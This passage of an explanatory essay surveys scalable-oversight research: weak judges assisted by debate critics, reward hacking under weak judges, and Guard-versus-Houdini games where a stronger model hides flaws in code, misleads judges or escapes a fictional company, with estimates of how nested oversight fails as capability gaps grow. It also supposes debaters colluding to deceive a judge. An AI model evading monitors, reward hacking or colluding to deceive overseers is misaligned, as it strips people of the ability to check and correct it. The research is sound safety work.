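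In experiments with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that the strong model gained more on tasks where its mistakes were less like its supervisor's. The low correlation between weak and strong judges is therefore useful in training as well as in voting. Skill alone is also a poor guide to choosing a supervisor, since a strong model might learn more from a slightly less accurate one that makes different mistakes.

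### Giving the weak judge arguments to check

A weak judge can ask for arguments and check them instead of weighing the strong judge's answer against her own. In *debate*, two AI models argue in front of a less capable judge, who decides which is right. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for its answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed. Neither copy had to defend a position it disagreed with. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows how much the judge's score changed compared with consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and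 recognising incorrect ones.

| Task | Strong model | Weak judge | Problems the strong model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
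| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be chance. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the results, because the first two pairs have almost the same gap and only one of them benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely reporting them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. This explanation is a well-supported guess, since there are only five pairs, and both conditions may simply reflect more capable models.

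Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. By contrast, a veto usually blocks many good proposals along with the bad ones. A critic that gives a reason, such as an input that makes the program fail, lets the judge reject a bad solution on evidence the judge can verify. This advantage depends on the subject, because an objection to a pension plan may be much harder to check than a failing program.

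Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Further rounds may matter more in training, where a model can learn to please its judge without giving right answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares training with one, two and three turns of argument. With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra turn helped the judge stay accurate as training went on. Three turns with the weak judge produced a model almost as accurate as two turns with the normal judge did, so argument can partly make up for a judge's lack of skill.

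The evidence is more encouraging for human judges than for AI ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made people significantly more accurate and changed far more of their beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Consultancy made them more confident but no more accurate, and the same could happen to a trustee who hears only from her adviser. For weaker AI judges, the results ranged from clear improvement to decline. When several similar AI judges discussed a question among themselves, wrong positions were at least as persuasive as right ones.

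### Oversight as the gap grows

An honest critic can help a weak judge, but a strong model might also try to defeat her. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested the second case by setting a usually weaker "Guard" against a "Houdini" instructed to get past it in four games. In one, a judge had to find the truth between two opposing debaters. In another, the Guard had to spot a harmful flaw that Houdini had hidden in a computer program. The others were Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer, and a war game in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company.

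They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is Houdini's rating in the game minus the Guard's. This is a log-odds scale in different units, on which every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A model's rating in a game needn't rise at the same rate as its general ability, however. Engels and colleagues fitted a line with a flat section at each end, because a model below some level can't play at all and one above some level can't improve.

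In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the game where attackers hid flaws in programs, the attackers gained more from general ability than the Guards did, mainly because more capable attackers wrote more flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of less capable attackers.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well oversight would work in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that the whole chain would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent with hidden flaws and 9.4 per cent in the war game. Success rates fall further as the gap grows. The effect of a gap therefore depends heavily on the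 task, and a weak judge is better placed in tasks where added skill helps the judge more than the opponent.

Adding intermediate stages doesn't always help, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose both players' ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and the Guard is 400 points less able than its opponent. If the game favours neither player, a single check succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two checks, each across a gap of 200 points, each check succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. If the game instead favours the Guard by 400 points, a single check succeeds 50 per cent of the time, two stages succeed 58 per cent of the time and three stages succeed 56 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues likewise found that training through intermediate models helped in chess, helped only a little on language questions and didn't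 help in reward modelling.

Even here, the researchers assigned the stronger model its hostile role. A model playing an escaping AI in a story may behave differently from one that has that aim itself, and Engels and colleagues doubt that the model could carry out its plans in practice. They also assume in their debates that the two debaters compete. Debaters with the same wrong values could cooperate to deceive the judge, who would then hear no useful objection from either.
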